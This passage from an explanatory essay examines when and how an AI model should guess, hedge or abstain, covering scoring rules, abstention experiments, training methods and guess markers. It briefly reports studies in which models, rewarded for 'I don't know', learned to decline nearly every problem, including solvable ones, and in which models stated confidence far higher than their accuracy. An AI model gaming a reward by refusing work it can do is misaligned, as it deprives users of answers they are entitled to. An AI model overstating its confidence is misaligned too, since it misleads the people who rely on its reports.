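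Suppose listeners take each named option to be twice as likely as each unnamed one, which is close to the ratio that best fitted the experiment. "1921 or 1922" would then suggest credences of about 0.33, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.17. The table shows how far the historian's credences would be from the model's real ones after each guess.

| Guess | Credences it suggests, 1921 to 1924 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
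| "1921" | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.052 |
| "1921 or 1922" | 0.33, 0.33, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.027 |
| "1921, 1922 or 1923" | 0.29, 0.29, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.042 |
| All four years | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.106 |

"1921 or 1922" is therefore the best guess here under both theories, but their predictions differ for a box with five red, three green, three yellow and one blue. Most people named either one colour or three, and fewer named two. The trade-off formula can't produce this pattern, because it implies that a guesser who cares enough about specificity to prefer one colour to two must also prefer two to three. The compression theory can explain it, because "red or green" wrongly suggests that green is more common than yellow.

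The results for individuals are less clear. The trade-off formula best fitted 27 participants and the compression theory 15, while seven seemed to name every colour with at least a certain number of balls. The remaining 15 were hard to classify. Some people always clicked on just one colour, which the formula can treat as a very high J, but they may have been lazy. Thirteen guesses per person may be too few to tell the theories apart. In simulations that used a simpler measure of fit, 64% of artificial participants who followed the compression theory looked as if they followed the trade-off, while only 5% of those who followed the trade-off looked as if they followed the compression theory. Every box in the main analysis had four colours, so the experiments don't test Skipper's objection about adding unlikely options.

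A further study suggests that listeners extract this kind of information. Thirty-six participants read someone's guess and judged which of two boxes the guesser had seen. On average, their judgements closely followed what the earlier participants' guesses would have implied, with a correlation of 0.81. They drew strong conclusions even from a guess that named all four colours, which is true of any box but suggests one with fairly even proportions. So if the model's answer to the historian were "1921, 1922, 1923 or 1924", it would certainly be right, but she might wrongly conclude that the model had assigned the four years roughly equal probabilities.

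### When the more specific claim seems more probable

Dorst and Mandelkern also use the trade-off to explain a famous error in reasoning, the conjunction fallacy. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice. They asked participants whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of participants chose it.

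Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that participants ranked the descriptions by how good they are as guesses. Linda may or may not be a bank teller and may or may not be a feminist, so there are four possibilities. "Feminist bank teller" rules out three of them, and "bank teller" rules out only two. If participants think there is an 80% chance that Linda is a feminist if she is a bank teller, the longer description has the higher expected value for any J above 2.44. That threshold is much lower than the 10.25 needed for "Yale" to be the best guess about Latif.

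Other experiments fit this explanation. Tentori and Crupi asked people whether a man called Mark was more likely to be a scientist, or a scientist who would win a 100-ticket lottery. The more tickets Mark held, the more people chose the second answer. The fallacy also shrinks or disappears when people estimate how many out of 100 women like Linda fit each description. The formula predicts this, because each answer is then a number and no number is more specific than another.

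Linnemann and Azhar explain the fallacy without J. People don't have exact credences about Linda, so two descriptions may seem about equally probable, and the more specific one then looks better overall. Tversky and Kahneman had considered an explanation based on informational value and thought it unlikely that participants understood the question that way. The hardest finding for any such explanation to account for is that people sometimes bet on the longer description, although a bet pays only if the description is true. Dorst and Mandelkern accept that betting this way is a mistake. They think people make it because they constantly judge how good guesses are and rarely have to judge separately how probable the guesses are.

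Readers of a model's answers can make the same mistake. In an earlier version of the treaty example, the model gave a probability of 0.25 that the states signed in Geneva in 1921. The answer "1921, in Geneva" is less likely to be true than "1921", even though it may sound better informed.

### Ranges for unknown quantities

A guess about a quantity is often a range. Quillien and Lucas (2022) point out in *The logic of guesses* that people asked for the population of the European Union would say something like "between 200 and 400 million", rather than describe a bell curve with a mean of 300 million and a standard deviation of 50 million.

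People often prefer a narrow range that is slightly wrong to a wide one that is right. Quillien, Bramley and Lucas asked 98 people to compare pairs of ranges after telling them the correct answer. The United Nations has 193 members, but 76% of participants thought "165 to 185" was a better answer than "40 to 300". The formula that best predicted their choices came from a 1995 study by Yaniv and Foster. It adds two penalties. One is the distance from the truth to the middle of the range, divided by the range's width. The other is the logarithm of the width, multiplied by a weight for specificity. At the best-fitting weight of 0.49, "165 to 185" gets a penalty of about 2.4 and "40 to 300" gets about 2.8. The compression theory predicted the choices almost as well.

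People may seem overconfident when researchers ask them for ranges because they prefer narrow ones. A 90% range should contain the truth 90% of the time, but people's ranges usually contain it only 40% to 60% of the time. In a blog post, Dorst and Mandelkern argue that people give guesses instead of true 90% ranges, trading some accuracy for informativeness. In the treaty example, a model that answered a request for a 90% range with "1921 to 1922" would be doing the same, since its credence in that range is only 0.70. The narrowest range that qualifies is 1921 to 1923.

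Dorst and Mandelkern cite a study in which people gave ranges of about the same width whether the researchers asked for 75% or 99% confidence. In another, people who had given ten 90% ranges estimated that about six were right, so they apparently knew the ranges were too narrow. In a study of 80% ranges, people captured the truth 39% of the time when they named a range directly and 57% of the time when they gave the lower and upper limits in separate answers. Dorst and Mandelkern explain the difference by noting that a narrower range rules out more answers, whereas "60 million" is no more specific than "50 million" as a lower limit.

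That explanation is probably incomplete. If giving the limits separately removes the reason to narrow the range, those answers should have been right about 80% of the time, but they were right only 57% of the time. Ordinary overconfidence may explain some of the gap.

One reader of the post suggested that people usually give ranges they are about 50% sure of and fail to widen them when a researcher asks for 90%. Dorst replied that the two explanations may be compatible. The experiment with known answers offers some support for the 50% figure. Its participants judged ranges as if each was about 1.35 standard deviations wide, and a range of that width around the middle of a bell curve contains about half the probability.

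Another reader argued that people who understood the request and had a reason to answer it accurately would still be irrational to give a narrow range. Dorst agreed that this would be a local mistake, but said the habit behind it could still be sensible. He also doubted that most experiments give people such a reason. Paying people for ranges that contain the truth would encourage absurdly wide ones. Paying them for being right exactly nine times out of ten would let them give nine ranges wide enough to be sure of containing the truth and a tenth that is deliberately wrong.

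All of this evidence comes from people, and a model's ranges may be too narrow for different reasons, or not too narrow at all. A developer can check whether they are too narrow by asking the model for 90% ranges on questions with known answers and counting how many contain the correct answer. Asking for the lower and upper limits separately would show whether the wording of the request matters.

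## Deciding whether to guess or to decline

So far the model has had to give the historian an answer, whether one year, several years or a range. If she also accepts "I don't know", the model must first decide whether any answer is worth giving. That depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### When answering pays

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for an error. If p is the probability of being right, the expected score for answering is

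p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p).

Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. If errors carry no penalty, the threshold is 0, and any chance of being right makes an answer worth giving. The table shows how the threshold and the expected scores of two answers about the treaty change as the penalty rises.

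| Penalty L | Threshold | "1921" | "1921 or 1922" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.40 | −0.20 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −5.00 | −2.00 |

At a penalty of 1, the model should decline rather than answer "1921". If the grader accepts two-year answers, it should answer "1921 or 1922". But by the same arithmetic, "1921, 1922 or 1923" is worth 0.80, and naming all four years a full point. A grader who accepts several years must therefore give less credit for vaguer answers, as the trade-off formula does. Otherwise, the model will do best by listing every candidate.

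Examiners penalised wrong answers long before anyone tested language models. The traditional correction for guessing on a multiple-choice exam with k options deducts 1/(k − 1) of a mark for each error. With four options, the penalty is a third of a mark, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 0.25. A candidate with no idea gains nothing on average by guessing, but one who leans towards an option still gains by choosing it. With a 0.40 chance of being right, the answer "1921" has an expected score of 0.40 − (0.60 × 1/3) = 0.20.

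A grader can get the same effect by rewarding abstention. A right answer earns 1, an error earns 0 and abstaining earns t, where t = L/(1 + L). Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 0.75, a test-taker should answer only when they are more than 75% likely to be right.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues prove that when a test marks "I don't know" as an error, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. They examined ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" may earn 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors earns 5 or 6.

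Grading only on accuracy can put a less reliable model ahead. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and hardly ever abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, even though it made nearly four times as many errors. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, o4-mini would average −0.56 and GPT-5-mini −0.05.

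Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric, because a model can't adjust to a penalty it isn't told about. When the instructions said that abstaining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and overtook o4-mini in accuracy, 21.8% to 20.2%. Its accuracy had been lower before because it was abstaining, not because it had less knowledge.

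They then tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the same questions, first without a stated rule and then with rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They also tried a simple way to reduce errors. The model answered twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. When the rule told it never to abstain, it chose the better answer instead. The table shows the share of questions each model got right.

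| Model | No rule stated | No rule, with check | Told to guess | Told to guess, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy when no rule was stated, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When a rule was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty.

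Stating the penalty helped even without the check. At a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, with smaller gains for the other two models. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so declining every question would have scored higher. All four models date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

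Kalai and colleagues call a negative score strong overconfidence, but it shows only that the answers the model gave were right less often than the threshold required. The model may have overestimated its chances of being right, or it may have estimated them well and failed to apply the threshold. In the second case, a developer won't fix the problem by improving the model's confidence estimates.

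### Overconfidence in a best guess

Kalai and colleagues also remark that nobody can be overconfident when errors carry no penalty, because the instructions are to always make a best guess. This is true of the choice to answer. With a threshold of 0, the model should name its most likely year whether its credence in that year is 0.40 or 0.04, so answering doesn't show overconfidence.

The remark doesn't apply to how the model words its answer. Asked for its best guess, the model could reply, "It was definitely 1921." It would be right to answer and to choose 1921, but it would be claiming far more certainty than a credence of 0.40 supports. It would get the same score as a model that said "1921, but I'm guessing", because SimpleQA grades each response only as right, wrong or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that these categories are deliberately simple and would like future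 tests to account for phrases such as "I would guess".

The gap affects tests that openly ask for guesses. The research group Epoch AI runs *SimpleQA Verified*, Google's 1,000-question version of SimpleQA, on new models, and since August 2026 it has told them that this is "a guessing game, not a test". Without that instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, so their scores partly reflected how willing they were to guess. Across the models that Epoch AI retested, the instruction cut the average rate of declining from 15% to under 1%. This is a sensible way to compare what models know. But a second model grades each reply by whether it contains the right information, so a model isn't penalized for presenting every guess as a fact.

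A grader could also score how an answer is worded. Suppose a flat answer scores 1 if right and −3 if wrong, an answer marked as a guess scores 0.5 if right and −0.25 if wrong, and abstaining scores 0. A marked guess then beats abstaining when the chance of being right is above a third, and a flat answer beats a marked guess when that chance is above about 0.85. If "1921" has a 0.40 chance of being right, the model should mark it as a guess, because the expected score is 0.05, compared with −1.40 for asserting it. A right guess has to score less than a right assertion, or the model would do best to mark every answer as a guess.

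### Does confidence make a model abstain?

To apply a threshold, a model has to base its decision on how confident it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* measured models' confidence on 1,000 four-option questions before offering them the chance to abstain. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was right 63.7% of the time when it had to choose. When it could abstain and was warned that it was better to be safe than sorry, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the others right. Its earlier confidence was a much better predictor of which questions it would skip than their difficulty was. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

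To find out whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They measured how its activity differed between questions it was confident about and questions it wasn't, then used that difference to push it towards high or low confidence on 500 new questions. Gemma normally abstained on 28.2% of these. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. As Gemma answered more questions, the share of its answers that were right fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

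This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but less conclusive evidence that it is confidence. The researchers chose the confident and unconfident questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstain option, so their intervention may have pushed Gemma directly towards or away from abstaining, as well as changing how sure it was. The finding that confidence predicts abstention doesn't have this problem, because the researchers measured confidence before they added the abstain option.

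Finally, the researchers told models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated level, and varied that level from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the level rose, but it was too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a stated level of only about 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at the 100% level.

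Other researchers have found that models respond much less to stated stakes. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100. At 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models barely abstained more often as the penalty rose, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

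Wang and colleagues calculated how the models would have scored if a program had applied the threshold to their stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this would have raised GPT-5-nano's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.69 to almost zero. Gemini 3 Flash's score would have risen only from −0.52 to −0.17, because its stated confidence, which averaged 89%, was often far too high. These results give some support to both explanations for negative scores, that models fail to apply the threshold and that some also overestimate their chances.

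*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* found that the wording of a prompt can affect how often models abstain far more than the confidence threshold it states. In tests of 12 versions of small open models with a stated threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less. Even when the prompt stated the probability that an answer was right, the threshold had little effect on whether most of the models gave that answer.

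Differences between the models and prompts may explain some of the conflict. *Causal Evidence* instructed models to rate their confidence first and then compare it with a stated threshold, while Wang and colleagues' models had to work out the threshold from a penalty. But the small open models ignored thresholds stated as plain percentages, while the larger models Kalai and colleagues tested responded to them.

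A developer can't assume that a model is applying the threshold just because it often abstains. A better check is to ask the same questions at two thresholds. The model shouldn't answer any question at the higher threshold that it declined at the lower one. One small open model failed a check of this kind, run across five thresholds, on about 40% of the questions.

### Training a model to abstain

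Developers can also build a threshold into training. *TIAR* (2026) points out that a common reward scheme, which gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, fixes the threshold at 0.50 however hard the questions are. That threshold could be too strict for trivia and too lax for medicine.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried to teach Qwen3-14B, an open Alibaba model, to answer only when its chance of being right was above a threshold set by the user. At a threshold of τ, a right answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong answer scored −τ and abstaining scored 0, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right was above τ. They used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. They trained the model on 504 trivia questions at thresholds of 0.60,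 0.75 and 0.90, then tested it mainly at 0.65 and 0.85 to see whether it could follow thresholds it hadn't practised.

They also tried leaving the model as it was and deciding separately which of its answers to show. In the simplest version, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and adjusted the resulting confidence using 500 questions with known answers. In a more elaborate version, they trained a separate selector on 8,000 examples to predict whether an answer was right. The table gives average results for the two test thresholds on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, and average scores on NQ-Open, a different set of questions.

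| Method | TriviaQA questions answered | Share of answers wrong | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| Best version of reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Model's own confidence, adjusted | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

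Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious but barely taught it to follow the requested threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of TriviaQA questions the model answered by only about two percentage points. The reduction was about the same when the training reward ignored the threshold.

Terven and colleagues suggest a possible difficulty with the training method, which samples several replies to a question and reinforces those that score better than the rest. If every reply is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all their rewards by the same amount, so how they compare doesn't change. The model can learn directly about the penalty for errors only when some replies are answers and others are abstentions.

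The selector did best on TriviaQA, but no method beat always abstaining on NQ-Open. The automatic grading rejected some right answers, but correcting the grades of the 150 responses that a person reviewed didn't change the main result. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* similarly reports that a confidence filter adjusted on TriviaQA did worse than always abstaining on another trivia set at a threshold of 0.75. Developers should therefore adjust and test a filter on the kind of questions their users ask.

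Training can also reward abstention too much. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied rewards of b for "I don't know" and r for a right answer. A model that answers correctly with probability p earns pr on average by answering, so training should favour answering when pr is greater than b. They tested this on school mathematics, with a small model that started out about 70% accurate, and on logic and programming tasks, where the easy reply was an unsupported verdict instead of "I don't know". In all these settings, no model stopped making real attempts when pr was greater than b, but many did when it was lower. In mathematics, this meant declining nearly every problem, including ones the model could solve. On the logic task, they could prevent the model from giving up by setting a high reward for successful attempts at first and lowering it once the model had improved.

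### A marked guess or silence

Now suppose the historian asks "When did they sign it?" and doesn't restrict how the model can reply. At a credence of 0.40, the model shouldn't assert that the year was 1921. It can offer 1921 as a guess or say that it doesn't know.

The case for guessing is that "I don't know" withholds useful information. The historian can't tell from it whether the model rates 1921 as more likely than the other years or has no basis for choosing. Suppose the treaty is in one of four boxes, one for each year. If she opens them in random order, she will open 2.5 boxes on average, including the one with the treaty. If she starts with 1921, the average falls to 2.2, and if the model gives her all four years in order of likelihood, it falls to 2.0. A wrong guess does little harm here because she won't accept any date until she has read the treaty. Guesses are useful whenever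 an answer is easier to check than to find, as with the title of a half-remembered film.

The case for declining is that people may treat a guess as an established answer. If a system says "1921, though I'm guessing," someone may enter 1921 in a catalogue as the date, which can't happen if the system says "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues say that in many applications it may be better to withhold doubtful answers than to give them to users, particularly users who disregard warnings of low confidence. OpenAI also argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

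Models may also guess when they have almost no relevant information. When OpenAI researchers asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it still gave three different wrong dates. Marking those dates as guesses would have been more honest but no more useful. A guess is worth giving only if the model leans toward one answer, and it has no such leaning if it would name a different date each time.

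A rough calculation shows how the stakes and the ease of checking affect the choice. Suppose the answer "1921, but that's a guess" has a 40% chance of being right, and declining is worth 0. The guess is worth 0.1 to a reader who checks it. To a reader who relies on it without checking, it is worth 1 if right and −L if wrong. When L is 1, relying on the guess loses 0.20 on average, so guessing is better than declining if the chance that the reader relies on it is below one in three. When L is 9, relying on it loses 5.00 on average, and the chance must be below about 2%.

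High stakes don't rule out a guess. A lawyer who is certain to read the treaty before counting a deadline can safely use a guess to find the right volume. But when an error would be very harmful, even a small chance that the lawyer won't read it is enough to make declining better. Guessing makes more sense when the answer is easy to check, because the guess is more useful and people are more likely to check it.

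According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. It's unclear from this ranking where a wrong answer belongs if the model marked it as a guess. When errors do little harm and answers are easy to check, it seems reasonable to prefer a model that offers marked guesses to one that declines to answer, even though some will be wrong.

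The model should usually offer a marked guess when it has a real leaning and the user can easily check it. It should decline when it has no leaning, or when an error would do serious harm and the user is unlikely to check. Even then it can often say something useful, such as "I don't know the year, but a published treaty series should give it." If a program will copy the answer into a database without anyone checking it, the model should leave the year blank when the penalty is 1 or more.

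## Wording an answer so that it is marked as a guess

Suppose the model decides to offer the historian 1921 as a guess. It then needs a guess marker, which is a word, phrase or data field that shows the answer is a guess. Neither "1921" nor "The treaty dates from 1921" contains one.

### What a marker has to convey

The historian needs to know at least that 1921 is a guess, so that she doesn't cite the model as an authority for the date. She can use the guess better if she also knows whether someone demanded an answer, how much more likely 1921 is than the other possible dates, and what the guess is based on.

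If she asked for a single year herself, she knows the model had to name one. But the requirement often comes from a developer's instruction that she can't see, and she may assume the model has narrowed the date down to one year. OpenAI (2025) gave a similar example in an earlier version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A developer tells the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The model should say that it can't use miles and then give the distance in kilometres. Giving only the kilometres would mislead the user by hiding the conflict. By the same reasoning, a model under a hidden instruction to name one year should say something like "I can give only one year here".

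The lead matters because the first guess may fail. With the credences in the treaty example, a historian who finds nothing in the 1921 box should try 1922 next, which then has a 0.50 chance of being right. If the model had instead given 1921 the same 0.40 but spread the rest evenly over six other years, each of those years would have a chance of only about 0.17 once she had ruled out 1921, and she might do better to look for a printed index. She could not tell from "1921, 40% likely" which of these situations she was in.

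When a model gives the reason for its guess, the user can tell whether the guess adds anything to what she already knows. Suppose she asks when two states signed a treaty, and the model guesses 1921 only because they signed most of their treaties in the early 1920s. If she already knew that, she shouldn't count the guess as further evidence. The model isn't obliged to give a reason, but doing so takes few words and prevents this mistake.

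An answer that conveys all of this might read: "You asked for one year, so I'd pick 1921. I'd put it at about 40% and 1922 at 30%. I'm going by when these states signed their other treaties, and I don't recall a record of this one."

### Seven markers compared

Most answers are shorter than that and leave something out.

| Device | The treaty answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "I guess" | "I guess it was 1921." | The demand, the lead and the basis |
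| "My best guess" | "My best guess is 1921." | The demand, the size of the lead and the basis |
| "If I had to pick" | "If I had to pick, I'd say 1921." | The lead and the basis |
| Stated probability | "There's a 40% chance that it was 1921." | The demand, the rivals and the basis, and arguably that it is a guess |
| Short list | "1921 or 1922, more likely 1921." | The demand, the size of the lead and the basis |
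| Data field | year: 1921; status: guess | Whatever has no field of its own |
| General disclaimer | "1921", above a notice that answers may contain errors | Everything about this answer in particular |

"I guess" is the weakest of these phrases because English speakers also use it to be polite or to show reluctance, as in "I guess we should go". "My best guess" is clearer and also means that no other answer ranks higher, but it can be used whether the answer leads the next one by one percentage point or by ninety.

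"If I had to pick" is most useful when nobody has demanded a single year. It then suggests that the model would otherwise have named several years, or none. When a historian has insisted on one year, the "if" no longer applies, and "Since you want one year" is more accurate.

A stated probability is precise, but it changes what the model is claiming. A model that says "There's a 40% chance that it was 1921" may be asserting something about the evidence, and the historian can fairly ask where the 40% comes from. If the model has no good answer, it has replaced a modest guess about a date with a poorly supported assertion about a probability. "I'd guess 1921, at about 40%" avoids most of this problem because it marks both the year and the number as guesses.

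The short list is the best brief answer if the historian will accept more than one year. The words "more likely 1921" are worth including because Quillien and colleagues' theory of guesses implies that listeners will otherwise assume the two years are equally likely.

A data field suits answers that a program will read, because the program doesn't have to interpret any phrasing. The field needs a value for "not known", or the model will have to guess what to enter. Similarly, if a confidence field is compulsory, a model that can't usefully estimate its confidence must enter a number anyway, and a reader of the database can't tell that number from a measured one.

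OpenAI noted in its 2025 Spec that ChatGPT has a disclaimer asking users to check important facts, whatever the model's response. The disclaimer doesn't really mark an answer as a guess, since it also appears under "1918" for the end of the First World War. OpenAI evidently didn't think the disclaimer was enough. In one of the Spec's examples, a user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. The reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" breaks the rules, while a good reply says that such dizziness is typically caused by that condition, lists other possible causes and suggests seeing a doctor.

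### Whether words can guarantee a guess

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, J. O. Urmson argued in 1952 that "I claim that it is sunny" works like "It is sunny, I claim", where "I claim" shows only how to take the rest. A listener who disagrees would say "No it isn't", not "No you don't", which would miss the point. Likewise, if a model says of a treaty's date, "I guess it was 1921", a colleague who has read the treaty would answer "No, it was 1922". The model couldn't defend its answer by saying that it had truthfully reported its own guess.

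William Lycan objects that if these opening phrases add nothing to the meaning, then "I claim that it is sunny" and "I conjecture that it is sunny" mean the same, which they plainly don't. But if the phrases do add to the meaning, and the sentences are about the speaker, it is hard to see how they commit the speaker to a view about the weather. Mitchell Green answers that the phrase does add to the meaning, but anyone who asserts "I assert that it is sunny" also takes on an asserter's commitment to its being sunny. Something similar holds for "I conjecture that", and presumably for "I guess that". So a model that says "I guess it was 1921" in earnest takes on only a guesser's commitment to 1921.

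The words "in earnest" raise a difficulty that Donald Davidson pointed out in 1979. The logician Gottlob Frege had used a special sign for assertion in his formal language, and later philosophers proposed signs for other forces. Davidson argued that no sign could guarantee that its user was asserting anything, because jokers, storytellers and actors would all use it to make their performances more convincing. Likewise, an actor playing a quiz contestant can say "My best guess is 1921" without guessing anything. R. M. Hare replied that a society could adopt a convention on which saying certain words counted as performing the act, even on stage. Green doubts that this helps with assertion, because assertion requires an intention and no convention can make it true that a speaker has one.

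Green accepts that no sign can show whether someone is performing a speech act, but he argues that if they are, a sign can show which act it is. His example is "If, as is the case, the globe is warming, then Antarctica will melt." An actor who says this on stage is committed to nothing, but someone who asserts the whole sentence is also committed to the claim that the globe is warming, because of the words "as is the case". "My best guess" can work similarly. It can't prove to the historian that the model is answering her question rather than, say, writing dialogue, but if the model is answering her, the phrase shows her that 1921 is a guess.

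Suppose a developer trains a model to begin every answer with "My best guess is". Like the lines of Davidson's actor, the phrase would then appear whatever the speaker's state. But a theatre audience knows it is watching a play, whereas the historian has asked a real question and received an answer. Green's condition therefore seems to hold, and the phrase still limits what the model has committed itself to, so even "My best guess is 1918", given as the year the war ended, would be only a guess.

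She can no longer tell from the phrase which answers have good support. Suppose the model answers 100 questions. It has good support for 60 of its answers, and 95% of those are right. The other 40 are guesses, and 40% of those are right. The total is 57 + 16 = 73 right answers. The table shows how accurate the marked and unmarked answers would be under different policies.

| Answers that carry the marker | Marked answers right | Unmarked answers right |
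|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73% |
| Half of the guesses | 40% | 81% |
| All of the guesses | 40% | 95% |
| All of the guesses and 20 of the known answers | 58% | 95% |
| Every answer | 73% | – |

If the model marks every answer as a guess, the historian can't tell which ones really are guesses any better than if it marks none. Marking every answer may still protect the developer from complaints, which is a reason to be suspicious of the practice. If the model marks only half of its guesses, she will trust some unmarked answers that she should have checked. If it marks 20 answers that aren't guesses, she will waste time checking them.

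### Whether models' hedges match their confidence

To study hedging, researchers have to turn words such as "probably" into numbers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) collected a large set of hedging expressions, had people rate how confident each one sounded, and built a small program that converts hedges into scores. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gave some of these ratings to several language models as a guide and had each model score how confident sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. The models had to judge only the wording, not whether a sentence was true. Using several models evens out the quirks of any one of them.

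Models seem to interpret hedges sensibly. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), a version of Meta's Llama 4 gave high scores to "almost certain" and "highly likely" and low ones to "probably not" and "highly unlikely". However, a low score does not always mean that the model lacks confidence in its statement. A model that outputs "It's highly unlikely that it was 1924" gives 1924 a low probability but may be very confident in that statement. A researcher who counts the sentence as unconfident would then misjudge the model's confidence.

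A model that interprets hedges well may still use them badly. Tao and colleagues found that most of the models they tested did poorly at expressing reliable confidence in words, although carefully designed prompts made their calibration and discriminability competitive. Discriminability means that right answers sound more confident than wrong ones, and a model needs it as well as calibration. The model that marked all 100 of its answers could be perfectly calibrated by saying "I'm about 73% sure" each time, but its wording wouldn't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

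*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier studies that point to several separate problems. Ulmer and colleagues found that models hedge little because they prioritize being helpful and decisive over expressing uncertainty. Eikema and colleagues found that models' hedging vocabulary was inconsistent. If a model says "probably 1921" one day and "possibly 1921" the next, both at a credence of 0.40, a reader can't learn what credence each word stands for. Numbers may be no more reliable. In a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues, models' stated confidence in their explanations averaged 94% and stayed close to the maximum regardless of the explanations' quality. From such a model, "1921, 94% sure" would do the historian more harm than a plain "I guess".

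In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, so the hedges carried some information. But if the paper's error rates all describe the same answers, the models hedged about 17% of the time and were wrong about 44% of the time, which means far too few of their wrong answers were hedged.

Developers can try to improve the calibration of a model's hedges by training or prompting. Eikema and colleagues improved it with Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which trains a model further on suitable examples. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses rewards during training for the same purpose.

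A simpler method is to ask for hedging in the prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* used two prompts that both asked for a full answer of at most one sentence. The second also told the model to convey any uncertainty "by precisely hedging this answer". A developer can run both versions on questions with known answers. If the extra instruction works, the new hedges should appear mostly on wrong answers. If they appear equally often on right and wrong answers, the instruction has only made the model sound more cautious. This is a real risk, since prompts that permit abstention can make models abstain far more often without making them better at choosing when to do so.

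### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training its Claude models, applies its honesty rules only to sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true. The rules don't cover performative assertions, which both sides know aren't direct expressions of the speaker's own views, such as the lines of a persuasive essay that the user requested.

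A guess doesn't fit neatly into either category. When the model picks 1921, it is giving its own view, unlike a line in an essay, but it isn't asserting that the treaty dates from 1921. The constitution's rule on calibration fits better, since it requires Claude to acknowledge its uncertainty when relevant and avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". This rules out both "It was 1921" at a credence of 0.40 and "My best guess is 1918" when the model knows the war ended that year.

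Another passage suggests when a model can leave out the marker. Anthropic says Claude may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes clear that it is answering within the practice. Similarly, if the historian writes "Give me your best guess", the reply "1921" needs no further marker unless it reaches somebody who hasn't seen the question.

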